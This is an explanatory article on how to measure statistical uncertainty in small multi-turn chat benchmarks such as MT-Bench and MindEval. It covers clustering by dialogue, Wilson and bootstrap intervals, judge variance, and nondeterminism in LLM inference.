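# Statistical uncertainty in small multi-turn chat benchmarks

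## What these benchmarks measure and why their scores vary

A chat benchmark is a set of test conversations that researchers use to compare large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each model answers the same requests, a grader (usually another language model) marks the answers, and the average mark becomes the model's score. In a multi-turn benchmark, the user replies at least once with a follow-up or new information, so the model must also keep track of what came before. Many of these benchmarks contain about a hundred conversations or fewer. The score is an estimate, because the same model would have scored somewhat higher or lower with other conversations or on another day. Researchers can use statistics to measure this variation and judge whether a gap between two models reflects a real difference.

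### MT-Bench

The standard example is MT-Bench, which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). It has 80 dialogues of two turns each, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. The researchers wrote ten dialogues by hand for each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. Most of the requests are open-ended, so a program cannot mark the replies against an answer key. Instead, a language model, called the judge, marks them. In 2023 the judge was OpenAI's GPT-4.

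In one of the writing dialogues, the first message asks for a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and the second asks the model to rewrite the post so that every sentence starts with the letter A. For the first rating, the judge receives only the first request and reply. Its instructions are to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, explain its assessment briefly, and then give a rating from 1 to 10. For the second rating, it receives the whole dialogue and instructions to focus on the second reply. If the post earns a 9 and the rewrite, in which a few sentences start with other letters, earns a 6, the dialogue averages 7.5. The benchmark score is the mean of all 160 ratings, so raising the rewrite's rating from 6 to 9 would raise the score by 3/160, or about 0.02.

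Gaps not much larger than that separate models on published leaderboards. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), a post by the group behind the benchmark, reported scores of 8.99 for GPT-4, 7.94 for GPT-3.5-turbo, 7.90 for Claude-v1 and 7.85 for Claude-instant-v1, with no error bars. The 0.04 gap between GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude-v1 is about six rating points out of the total of about 1,270 that each model received. Claude-v1 scored higher on first replies alone, 8.15 to 8.08.

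Those models are long obsolete, but researchers still use the benchmark. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) ran it on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among others, in *CyclicJudge*. The old results also remain useful for statistical work. The *MT-Bench* entry in Stanford AIMS's benchmark database describes a release of GPT-4's individual ratings for 34 chat models, and the uncertainty of an average is hard to work out without the individual ratings.

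### Scripted and simulated users

MT-Bench's user messages are scripted, so every model receives the same second message regardless of its first reply. This keeps the test identical for all models, but the follow-up has to make sense after any reply. *TurnFlow* (2026), a newer multi-turn benchmark, objects that real users react to what the model has just told them. The alternative is a simulated user, a second language model that writes the user's messages during the test.

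*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated patient to test models as providers of mental health support. The fixed part of the benchmark is a set of 50 patient profiles, each with a life story and symptoms. Claude Haiku 4.5 plays the patient and opens with a greeting, then the two sides exchange 20 messages, ten each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judges the conversation as a whole. The benchmark is harder to game because each model gets fresh conversations, so no transcript exists for a developer to train on.

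*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) simulates a user who reveals a task bit by bit. It splits existing one-message tasks into pieces. For example, a word problem about making snowballs becomes an opening question (how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?) and several facts revealed later, such as how many he makes in an hour and how many melt. GPT-4o-mini plays the user, picking the piece that fits best at each point and rephrasing it. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) later used its 103 mathematics problems as a test set.

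A simulated user produces a new transcript on every run, so the items chosen for the benchmark are the profiles or instructions. Each one counts as one dialogue for statistical purposes.

| Benchmark | Dialogues | Turns in each | User | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 | 2 | scripted | 1–10 for each turn, by a judge |
| MindEval | 50 | 10 | simulated | 1–6 on five criteria for the whole dialogue, by a judge |
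| Mathematics set of Laban and colleagues | 103 | about 5 on average | simulated | right or wrong, against a known answer |

(Zhu and colleagues, who also ran MindEval, report its scores on a scale of 1 to 5.)

### Why the sets stay small

Writing good dialogues takes expert time. Zheng and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, and clinical psychologists helped design every component of MindEval. LMSYS announced in June 2023 that it was expanding MT-Bench to a thousand questions, partly by having language models write them. Automation reduces the time needed. Laban and colleagues had GPT-4o propose how to split the instructions, then spent only one to four hours manually checking each task of 90 to 120 instructions.

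Running the dialogues takes money and time. Laban and colleagues ran ten conversations for each combination of model, instruction and format, which multiplied their costs by ten. They simulated more than 200,000 conversations, covering 15 models and 600 instructions across six tasks, for about $5,000. Time can be the tighter limit. In *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026), a four-hour budget allowed between 55 and 134 simulated conversations, depending on how quickly the model under test responded. With a fixed time budget, slower models get less precise scores because they complete fewer conversations.

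Human ratings are slow and expensive, which is why Zheng and colleagues turned to GPT-4 as a judge. The number of judgments the model must make depends on the scoring format. In pointwise scoring, the judge gives each reply or conversation a score on a scale, as in the Hawaii example. In pairwise scoring, the judge compares two models' replies to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. For 34 models and 80 dialogues, pointwise scoring covers 2,720 conversations, while comparing every pair takes 44,880 comparisons, or twice that if the judge sees each pair in both orders. However, Zheng and colleagues noted that pointwise scores may miss subtle differences between two models and are likely to shift more when the judge changes.

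### Where the variation comes from

Five things could have turned out differently in a test of this kind, and each needs its own check.

| Source | What could have been different | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of dialogues (dialogue sampling noise) | The authors could have written other, equally suitable dialogues | The spread of scores from one dialogue to the next; never a repeat on the same dialogues |
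| The model's replies (generation noise) | The model chooses words partly at random and may answer differently next time | A second run: a complete new pass with newly generated replies |
| The simulated user, if there is one | The language model in the user's role may phrase or order its messages differently | A second run, which mixes this source with generation noise |
| Judge reruns | The judge may rate the same saved reply 7 once and 8 the next time | A second scoring of the saved replies |
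| Choice of judge | Another judge may be stricter or prefer another style | Scores from a different judge; never a rerun of the same one |

The spread of scores across five runs of MT-Bench measures the combined randomness of the model and the judge, but not the variation due to the choice of dialogues. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how this can mislead with an example in which model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52. Both models are deterministic, so their scores are the same on every run. But if A has an even chance of being right on any question drawn from the same source, its number of correct answers on a new set of 100 has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so a two-question lead could easily vanish on another set.

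The underlying rule is the law of total variance. For one model's score on a randomly chosen dialogue:

total variance = variance of the dialogues' long-run average scores + average variance of repeated scores on the same dialogue

Repeated runs on the same dialogues let us estimate only the last term. Averaging many runs can shrink that term towards zero, but it doesn't reduce the variance between dialogues.

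### Two questions a score can answer

The choice of dialogues matters if the reader wants to know how well the model would do on similar dialogues, and not just on these particular 80. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates these two questions. *New Report*, NIST's summary of that work, defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" as performance across the broader universe of similar questions. The estimate may be much the same for both, but the uncertainty is larger for generalized accuracy because it includes the luck of which questions ended up in the benchmark. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

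Sometimes only the fixed set of questions matters, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test whose questions are public. But people don't choose a chatbot for how well it handles one particular task, such as rewriting a blog post about Hawaii, and a claim that one model is better at conversation is about dialogues outside the benchmark. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore treats test questions as draws from an unseen "super-population".

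MT-Bench's 80 challenging dialogues were written to a plan, so treating them as a random sample from a larger pool is a convenient fiction. The population is best thought of as the dialogues the same writers might have produced to the same plan, which are quite different from what users type into chatbots. Zhu and colleagues also treat dialogues as interchangeable draws, and list that assumption among the limitations of their analysis. The assumption is still useful, because the alternative is to treat the choice of dialogues as if it involved no chance.

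### Standard error and confidence interval

The standard error of an average is the standard deviation that the average would show if someone repeated the measurement many times, here with new dialogues each time. Nobody has to carry out the repetitions. If s is the standard deviation of the dialogue scores and n the number of dialogues, a good estimate is

standard error = s / √n

Suppose a model averages 7.5 on 80 dialogues, with a standard deviation of 1.8 across the dialogue scores. The standard error is 1.8 / √80, or about 0.20. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average, from 7.1 to 7.9. If the benchmark were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true average. Most individual dialogues will score outside the interval, since it estimates the average rather than the range of scores.

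This formula accounts for generation noise and judge rerun noise as well as the choice of dialogues, because each dialogue's score comes from one set of replies and one scoring of them. For the fixed-set question, the formula gives intervals that are too wide, as NIST points out, because it includes differences between dialogues that would not change in a repeat.

The square root makes precision expensive. Halving the standard error in the example takes 320 dialogues. Narrowing the interval to 0.04 on either side, the size of the gap between GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude-v1 in 2023, would take about 7,800. (Comparing two models dialogue by dialogue usually needs fewer.)

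Extra conversations on the same problems reduce uncertainty less than the same number of conversations on new problems. Chen and colleagues held ten conversations on each of their 103 problems, 1,030 in all. Llama-3.1-8B without their special training solved 44.7%. They estimated a 95% interval of 38.3% to 51.4% by repeatedly resampling the data. With one conversation on each of 1,030 different problems, the interval would have been about 3 points either side, less than half as wide. They write that a larger set would strengthen their results.

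### Noise and bias

All of these calculations deal with noise, meaning errors that differ from one dialogue or reply to the next and tend to cancel in an average. Bias is an error in the same direction every time. If a judge rates every reply half a point too high, going from 80 dialogues to 8,000 narrows the confidence interval but leaves the average half a point too high.

The choice of judge can appear as either variance or bias. Zhu and colleagues describe each rating as the sum of the model's average score from a panel of judges, an effect of the dialogue, an effect of the particular reply, a constant offset for the judge, and a remainder. Using more dialogues averages out everything except the panel average and the judge's offset. Picking one judge at random from the panel adds variance to the score because judges have different offsets, but once the judge is chosen, the offset is a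 fixed bias. Only more judges can reduce it. Any bias that the whole panel shares remains in the panel average, and comparing the judges with one another cannot reveal it. A judge's offset can change the order of the models only if it favours some models over others.

Simulated users also introduce bias. The psychologists who worked on MindEval found that the simulated patients shared their feelings too openly and accepted suggestions too readily. Adding another 500 profiles with the same patient model would make the scores more precise, but they would still measure how well a chatbot handles unusually cooperative patients.

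## Putting a confidence interval on one model's score

In the formula s / √n, n should count independent observations. MT-Bench gives each model 160 ratings, two for each of its 80 dialogues. The two ratings in a dialogue are related because both replies deal with the same topic and the second builds on the first. For example, a model that writes a weak blog post about Hawaii will probably struggle to rewrite it. The benchmark therefore has 80 independent observations, and an interval that assumes 160 will usually be too narrow.

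### Dialogues, not turns

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of Miller's paper, recommends grouping the results by whatever unit the test's designers selected. In a reading test with several questions about each passage, that unit is the passage, and in a chat benchmark it is the dialogue.

The size of the correction follows from the variance of a sum. Suppose every dialogue has m turns, each rating has variance σ², and any two ratings from the same dialogue have correlation ρ. The variance of a dialogue's total then has m terms of σ² and m(m − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing the total by m to get an average divides the variance by m², which leaves

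variance of a dialogue's average = (σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The benchmark score averages n independent dialogues, so its variance is n times smaller:

variance of the score = σ² / (nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first part, σ² / (nm), is the variance that nm unrelated turns would give, and the bracket corrects for grouping. The bracket equals 1 when ρ = 0 and rises to m when ρ = 1, at which point rating the extra turns makes the score no more precise.

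If the standard deviation is 2 points per turn, treating the 160 ratings as independent gives a standard error of 2 / √160, or 0.16. If the correlation is 0.5, the bracket is 1.5, so the correct standard error is √1.5 times as large, or 0.19. A 95% interval calculated from the smaller figure would contain the true average only about 89% of the time.

The error grows with the number of ratings per dialogue. If a judge rated each turn of a ten-turn dialogue, the same correlation would give a bracket of 5.5, and the correct standard error would be 2.3 times the naive one. The same error occurs when a judge rates each dialogue on several criteria. MindEval's judge rates each of 50 conversations on five criteria, and if those ratings correlate at 0.5, treating them as 250 observations understates the standard error by a factor of 1.7.

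Averaging the ratings within each dialogue and applying s / √n to the 80 averages gives the correct standard error without an estimate of ρ. In the example, the averages have a standard deviation of 1.73, and 1.73 / √80 is again 0.19. This method also works if follow-up turns are harder than opening turns, as they may be. That difference inflates the standard deviation of the 160 separate ratings, but it adds no sampling error because any set of 80 two-turn dialogues contains 80 follow-ups.

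Researchers still calculate intervals as if every turn were an independent observation. Ma, Liu and colleagues (*SHALLOWDEFEND*, 2026) trained models to resist harmful requests spread over several turns, and used MT-Bench to check that the models stayed helpful. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, they report a score of 6.20 ± 0.41 for the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 95% interval over 160 turn scores. If the two ratings in a dialogue correlate at 0.5, the interval should be about ± 0.50. For their average safety score, they did group related conversations before calculating an interval.

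### Dialogues of different lengths

When some dialogues have more turns than others, the simple bracket no longer applies. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller gives a clustered standard error that works for groups of any size. For N turns with average score s̄,

clustered SE² = naive SE² + (1 / N²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over all pairs of different turns i and j in the same dialogue, counting each pair in both orders. Suppose the average is 7.5. A dialogue with ratings of 9 and 9 adds 1.5 × 1.5 twice, which raises the standard error. A dialogue with ratings of 9 and 6 subtracts the same amount, because one rating is 1.5 above the average and the other is 1.5 below it. If every dialogue has the same number of turns, the formula gives nearly the same result as the method of dialogue averages.

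When dialogues differ in length, benchmark designers also have to choose which average to report. Averaging over all turns gives a 20-turn dialogue ten times the weight of a 2-turn dialogue, while averaging the dialogue averages gives them equal weight. The two scores measure different quantities and have different standard errors.

Miller's results for Anthropic models show how much grouping can increase the standard error. MGSM has 2,500 mathematics questions, in 250 groups of ten translations. Its clustered standard error was 1.62 percentage points, against 0.86 without clustering. Solving the bracketed term for the correlation, using that ratio of 1.88, gives only about 0.28 among the translations. The ratio was about 3 on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and only 1.1 on the reading test RACE-H.

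### Pass or fail

Some benchmarks record only whether the model completed the task. If a model passes 70 of n = 100 dialogues, its pass rate p is 0.7 and the usual standard error is √(p(1 − p) / n), or 4.6 percentage points. The normal-approximation 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the pass rate, from 61.0% to 79.0%.

That formula estimates the standard error from the observed pass rate, which causes trouble near the ends of the scale. A model that passes 20 out of 20 gets a standard error of zero and an interval with no width, as if its success were certain. A model that passes 19 out of 20 gets an interval that runs past 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in intervals for real models on a 20-question test of tool use. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent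 observations follow a roughly normal distribution. It is the justification for the 1.96.)

Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, avoids the problem by working from the possible true rates. It includes every true rate for which the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard errors, calculating the standard error from that true rate. If the true rate were 60.4%, the standard error would be 4.9 points and a result of 70% would lie exactly 1.96 of them above it. If the true rate were 78.1%, the standard error would be 4.1 points and 70% would lie 1.96 of them below. Wilson's interval for 70 out of 100 is therefore 60.4% to 78.1%. Solving the quadratic equation gives the general formula, with z = 1.96:

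[p + z² / 2n ± z √(p(1 − p) / n + z² / 4n²)] / (1 + z² / n)

A Bayesian calculation gives nearly the same answer. It starts by treating every true pass rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. After 70 passes and 30 failures, the true rate has a Beta distribution with parameters 71 and 31, one more than each count. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of that distribution. Strictly, this is a credible interval, meaning the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it, given the starting assumption.

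| Passes | Normal formula | Wilson | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 61.0–79.0% | 60.4–78.1% | 60.4–78.1% |
| 19 of 20 | 85.4–104.6% | 76.4–99.1% | 76.2–98.8% |
| 20 of 20 | 100–100% | 83.9–100% | 83.9–99.9% |

The choice of method hardly matters for a score of 70 out of 100, but for 19 out of 20 the normal formula puts the lower end of the interval 9 points too high. Both alternatives to the normal formula assume one independent result per dialogue, so they don't suit a test that runs each dialogue several times and pools the results.

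### The bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the formula with a simulation. It treats the dialogues in the benchmark as a stand-in for the population they came from, and draws new benchmarks from them. For MT-Bench, the percentile version works as follows:

1. Keep each dialogue together with all its ratings, including those from repeated runs.
2. Draw 80 dialogues at random from the 80, putting each one back before the next draw. Some will appear two or three times, and on average about 29 will not appear at all.
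3. Calculate the benchmark score on this resample exactly as for the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 scores. The 250th and the 9,750th are the ends of the 95% interval.

The first step matters most. Someone who draws 160 separate turns makes the same mistake as someone who divides by √160.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Text Misleads*, used this method on a test of how well models understand recorded conversations. One part has 333 questions from 113 dialogues, and in each question the words suggest one answer and the tone of voice another. The researchers resampled the dialogues 10,000 times, keeping each dialogue's questions together. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which saw only the transcripts, answered 47.7% correctly, with an interval of 41.0% to 54.1%. This interval is 13.1 points wide, compared with 10.7 under the normal formula for 333 independent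 questions. For DeepSeek V3.1, the two methods give almost the same width, 10.3 and 10.4 points. The effect of grouping depends on the model as well as the benchmark, so a correction factor from one model's results may not suit another's.

For a plain average, the bootstrap has little advantage over the formula, and Miller considers it unnecessary there. It is useful for scores whose standard error has no simple formula, such as a median or an average divided by a cost. Engineers at the job-search company Indeed recommend the bootstrap as a single method for all these cases. They compared it with the normal formula in a 2026 simulation with 200 inputs and five runs on each. The true accuracy fell within 95.2% of the bootstrap intervals and 94.7% of the normal intervals, and the average widths were almost identical.

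### Several runs of each dialogue

Repeated runs form groups in the same way as turns. Ten conversations about the same word problem, for example, all share its difficulty.

Chen and colleagues used a hierarchical bootstrap on their ten conversations for each of 103 problems. Each resample draws 103 problems with replacement, then draws ten conversations with replacement from the ten for each drawn problem. Llama-3.2-3B's solve rate was 39.2%, with an interval of 33.0% to 45.8%.

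The second draw seems necessary, since the model could have replied differently, but it counts that variation twice. Write B and W for the two terms in the law of total variance: B between dialogues, W between repeated runs of the same dialogue. With k runs on each of n dialogues,

variance of the score = (B + W / k) / n

Each dialogue's observed average already includes random variation from its k runs. The observed averages therefore have variance B + W / k, where B is the variance of the dialogues' true averages and W is the variance between runs of the same dialogue. Resampling whole dialogues reproduces this variance. Resampling the runs within each dialogue as well adds almost another W / k.

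Indeed's simulation shows the effect for an imaginary classifier with a true accuracy of 70%, using 2,000 complete tests for each setting. With 200 inputs and five runs on each, intervals from resampling whole inputs contained the true accuracy 95.2% of the time and were 5.9 points wide on average. Hierarchical intervals contained it 98.9% of the time and were 7.8 points wide. The simulation exaggerates the difference because nearly all its variation came from repeated runs. For Llama-3.2-3B, working back from the published figures suggests that resampling problems alone would give an interval about 12 points wide instead of 12.8. Hierarchical intervals are therefore wider than necessary, but only slightly with ten runs per problem.

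Another variant in Indeed's simulation took the most common answer across the five runs and resampled these majority answers. Its intervals almost never contained the true accuracy. A majority vote of five runs is right more often than a single run, so the intervals estimated the accuracy of the vote rather than that of a single run. A chat benchmark would have the same problem if it kept only the best of several replies and reported the result as the model's ordinary score.

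### How often the intervals contain the truth

A simulation can check how often an interval contains the true value, because its designer knows that value. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0 and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 benchmarks at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), making 80,000 in total. They calculated intervals for each benchmark by several methods, using 10,000 resamples for the bootstrap, and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate.

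At 100 questions, nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and they did so less often on smaller sets. Bootstrap intervals had much the same problem. If a model passes every dialogue, every resample contains only passes, so the bootstrap interval also has zero width. Coverage for the Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to 95% at all four sizes. The Clopper–Pearson interval (1934), which guarantees at least 95% coverage, was wider than necessary. For 70 passes out of 100, it runs from 60.0% to 78.8%.

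The figure of 92.5% is an average over all true pass rates, and the normal interval fails mostly at rates near 0% or 100%. In a binomial calculation with 100 dialogues, it contains a true rate of 70% about 95% of the time, as it should. It contains a true rate of 95% only 88% of the time, compared with 97% for Wilson's interval. The warning therefore matters most for benchmarks where strong models pass nearly every dialogue.

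The main simulation also favours the Beta interval somewhat, because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes. Bowyer and colleagues checked this by drawing the true rates from other distributions, including one concentrated around 83%. The Beta intervals were then too wide on small sets, but the problem shrank as the number of questions grew. Wilson's interval doesn't assume a distribution for the true rate, so it is the easier choice for a single pass rate.

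On small sets, the normal formula gives intervals that are too narrow even with Miller's clustered standard error. The researchers found this in a second experiment, where they grouped the questions into tasks of varying difficulty, much as turns belong to dialogues. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups reached the right coverage at every size. In that model, the chat model under test has an overall pass rate, each task has its own rate scattered around the overall rate, and the chance of passing each question is its task's rate. The calculation took at most a fifth of a second, which is negligible compared with the time needed to run the conversations.

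### Ratings near the top of the scale

Wilson's method does not work for ratings from 1 to 10 because it relies on the average determining the variance. That is true of pass/fail results, but two models that both average 9 can have very different spreads. The usual choice for ratings is a t-interval on the dialogue averages, which replaces 1.96 with a slightly larger number because s is itself an estimate. With 80 dialogues that number is 1.99, so the change is negligible.

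The shape of the distribution is more of a concern. A strong model may get 9s and 10s on almost every dialogue and very low marks on the few it gets badly wrong. Suppose 95% of dialogues would average 9.5 and the other 5% would average 2, for a true score of 9.125. The rare failures then account for all the variation, so a benchmark that happens to include few of them gives a score that is too high and a standard deviation that is too small. With 80 dialogues, a nominal 95% interval contains the true score about 91% of the time. About 9% of intervals lie entirely above the true score, and almost none lie entirely below it. The usual interval is therefore most likely to be too high for models near the top of the leaderboard.

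The percentile bootstrap has the same weakness, since it can't draw failures that are missing from the data. A refinement called BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) shifts the ends of the interval to allow for skew. When Indeed tried it on a measure of agreement with a skewed distribution, coverage rose by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. But BCa is least reliable where the problem is worst, because it estimates the skew from the same few dialogues.

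Ratings also have no obvious Bayesian equivalent of the Beta interval. One could treat the ten possible ratings as categories and start with one imaginary observation in each, but those observations average 5.5 and would pull a mean score of 9 on 80 dialogues down to 8.6. Bowyer and colleagues tested pass/fail results and the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, so their recommendations don't settle which interval to use for ratings.

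A simple safeguard is to report the share of low-scoring dialogues next to the average. If 2 of 80 dialogues score below 5, Wilson's interval for that share is 0.7% to 8.7%. The interval is wide because 80 dialogues are too few to estimate the rate of rare failures precisely.

### Categories of ten dialogues

MT-Bench has ten dialogues in each of its eight categories, and people often compare models by category. With a standard deviation of 1.8, the standard error of a category average is 1.8 / √10, or 0.57. The t multiplier for ten observations is 2.26, so a category average of 7.5 has a 95% interval of 6.2 to 8.8. A percentile bootstrap interval would be about 18% narrower because it doesn't account for uncertainty in the standard deviation. With ten dialogues, the t-interval is better, though one very low score can still distort it.

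Bowyer and colleagues argue that sub-tasks are too different to count as draws from one population, and that researchers should analyse each separately. Researchers can still give an interval for the overall score, but the right one depends on whether the benchmark's categories are fixed.

Suppose dialogue scores have a standard deviation of 1.6 within each category, and the true category averages have a standard deviation of 0.8. If any new version of the benchmark would have the same eight categories with ten dialogues in each, only the variation within categories contributes to the standard error, which is 1.6 / √80, or 0.18. A bootstrap can match this by drawing ten dialogues from each category in every resample. The ordinary formula uses the combined standard deviation of 1.8 and gives 0.20, which is slightly too large.

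If the eight categories are meant to represent chat in general, and other categories would have served equally well, they should be treated as a sample. The variance of the score is then 0.8² / 8 + 1.6² / 80, which gives a standard error of 0.33. Adding more dialogues to each category would barely reduce it, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only eight categories. Published intervals for MT-Bench treat the categories as fixed or ignore them, so they apply only to requests of these eight kinds.

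### What resampling dialogues leaves out

Each of the 10,000 resamples reuses existing ratings, so if GPT-5 mini judged all 80 dialogues, the interval doesn't reflect how another judge's ratings might differ. Ma and colleagues compared verdicts from six judges, along with the model's own verdict, on whether 3,738 conversations had ended in a harmful reply, and found that they were only moderately correlated. The paper's intervals for its safety scores don't include that disagreement.

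The bootstrap also treats the benchmark's construction as fixed. Lu and colleagues state that their intervals exclude the uncertainty from building the benchmark or labelling the answers in a different way. Seven reviewers checked 350 of their 501 questions, and the team revised or dropped questions for which the audio evidence was unclear. Another team might have judged that evidence differently and kept different questions, but the resamples include only the questions this team kept.

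For a curated test set, Indeed recommends reading the interval as a measure of how much the score depends on the particular items in it. The interval of 7.1 to 7.9 around an MT-Bench score of 7.5 allows for other dialogues written to the same plan, but not for a different mix of categories. Suppose the model averages 4.5 on mathematics, which makes up an eighth of the benchmark. If mathematics made up a quarter instead, the model would score about 7.07, just outside the interval, with the same average in every category.

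## Rerunning the same model: seeds and decoding temperature

Two runs of the same model on MT-Bench usually give slightly different scores. The size of this generation noise depends partly on the decoding settings, which are the rules for turning a model's predictions into text. Some noise can remain even under settings that should make every reply identical.

### How a model samples a reply

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the logits z into probabilities and draws the next token at random from them:

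pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. Suppose only three tokens are possible, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.7, they are 77%, 18% and 4%, and at T = 0.1 the top token has a probability of 99.995%. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so at that setting software always picks the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

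A number generator produces the random draws, starting from a value called the decoding seed. In principle, the same model with the same prompt, settings and decoding seed gives the same reply. A training seed sets the model's random starting weights or the order of its training data, so changing it produces a different model. Runs with new decoding seeds show how much one finished model's score varies. A claim that a training method improves chat ability also requires several models trained with different training seeds, because a single training run may have gone well by chance.

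Fixing the decoding seed makes a run easier to reproduce, but the score still depends on which seed the researcher picked, so measuring generation noise requires runs with different seeds. Giving two models the same seed doesn't cancel their noise, because the same random number will often select different tokens when the models assign different probabilities to them.

### MT-Bench's temperatures

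MT-Bench sets the temperature by category. A script by the developer gblazex reproduces the values from the benchmark's code: 0.7 for writing and roleplay, 0.1 for science and engineering and for the humanities, and 0 for extraction, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Most of the intended randomness is therefore in the writing and roleplay dialogues, which make up 20 of the 80.

Suppose the score of each of those 20 dialogues has a standard deviation of 1 point from run to run, and the other 60 scores never change. The benchmark score would then have a run-to-run standard deviation of √20 / 80, or 0.06. If all 80 dialogues varied that much, the standard deviation would be 0.11. For the average of the ten writing dialogues alone, it would be 0.32, so reruns matter most for comparisons in writing and roleplay.

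The other categories may still contribute, because a small change in wording can change the rating a lot. A single changed step in a mathematics reply can make a right answer wrong, whereas two quite different travel posts about Hawaii might both receive an 8.

According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models return an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but the default. All 80 MT-Bench dialogues must then run at the default temperature, which allows random draws in the four categories where the benchmark specifies greedy decoding. The scores are also not strictly comparable with those of older models run at the original settings.

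### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same reply

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but repeated requests can still produce different text because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. If the order changes, the logits may change slightly, which can be enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. The text after that token can then differ too, because each token depends on the ones before it.

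Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that this variation comes mainly from changes in batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. People often attribute the variation to the unpredictable order in which a graphics processor (GPU) finishes parallel calculations, but in the paper's test, repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time.

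To measure the effect, the lab asked Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

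That Qwen model is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. When experts' scores are nearly tied, rounding can also change which ones the router picks, and the token then goes through different calculations. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the same operation may also give different values on another GPU or with another version of the PyTorch library.

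These differences change the text far more often than they change the final answer to a mathematics problem. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran two models on the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K, using greedy decoding at three levels of server load.

| Model | Problems with changed text | Problems with a changed answer | Accuracy at the three loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 790 (60%) | 33 (2.5%) | 93.7–94.0% |
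| Llama-3.1-70B (no experts) | 484 (37%) | 16 (1.2%) | 94.6–94.9% |

The accuracy barely moved because few answers changed and some of the changes cancelled out. Chat benchmark scores are more sensitive to changes between runs because the judge reads the whole reply, and any change in the text can affect the rating. In a multi-turn dialogue, a changed first reply also changes the context for the second.

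### Deterministic serving

Thinking Machines Lab solved this by rewriting the basic GPU programs, called kernels, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. Generation was slower, though. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement.

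vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running models, now include deterministic modes based on this idea. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested four configurations of these modes by comparing logits bit by bit. With Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four matched in every test. With Gemma3-4B, all four had mismatches in every category of test, including one where the server reused stored calculations from an earlier request. That category matters for multi-turn benchmarks, because the second turn begins with the text of the first, and a server may either reuse its earlier calculations or redo them. A mismatch in the logits changes the reply only if it alters the choice of a token, so these results don't show how often the text would differ.

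Speed remains the main obstacle to deterministic output. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for it can cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%, and *CoRun* (2026) measured losses of up to 74% from batch-invariant operations. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard modes, while their system, Detent, took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Detent keeps the fast kernels but stops the batch from affecting which one the software uses. Its outputs match only when the model, hardware and software stay the same.

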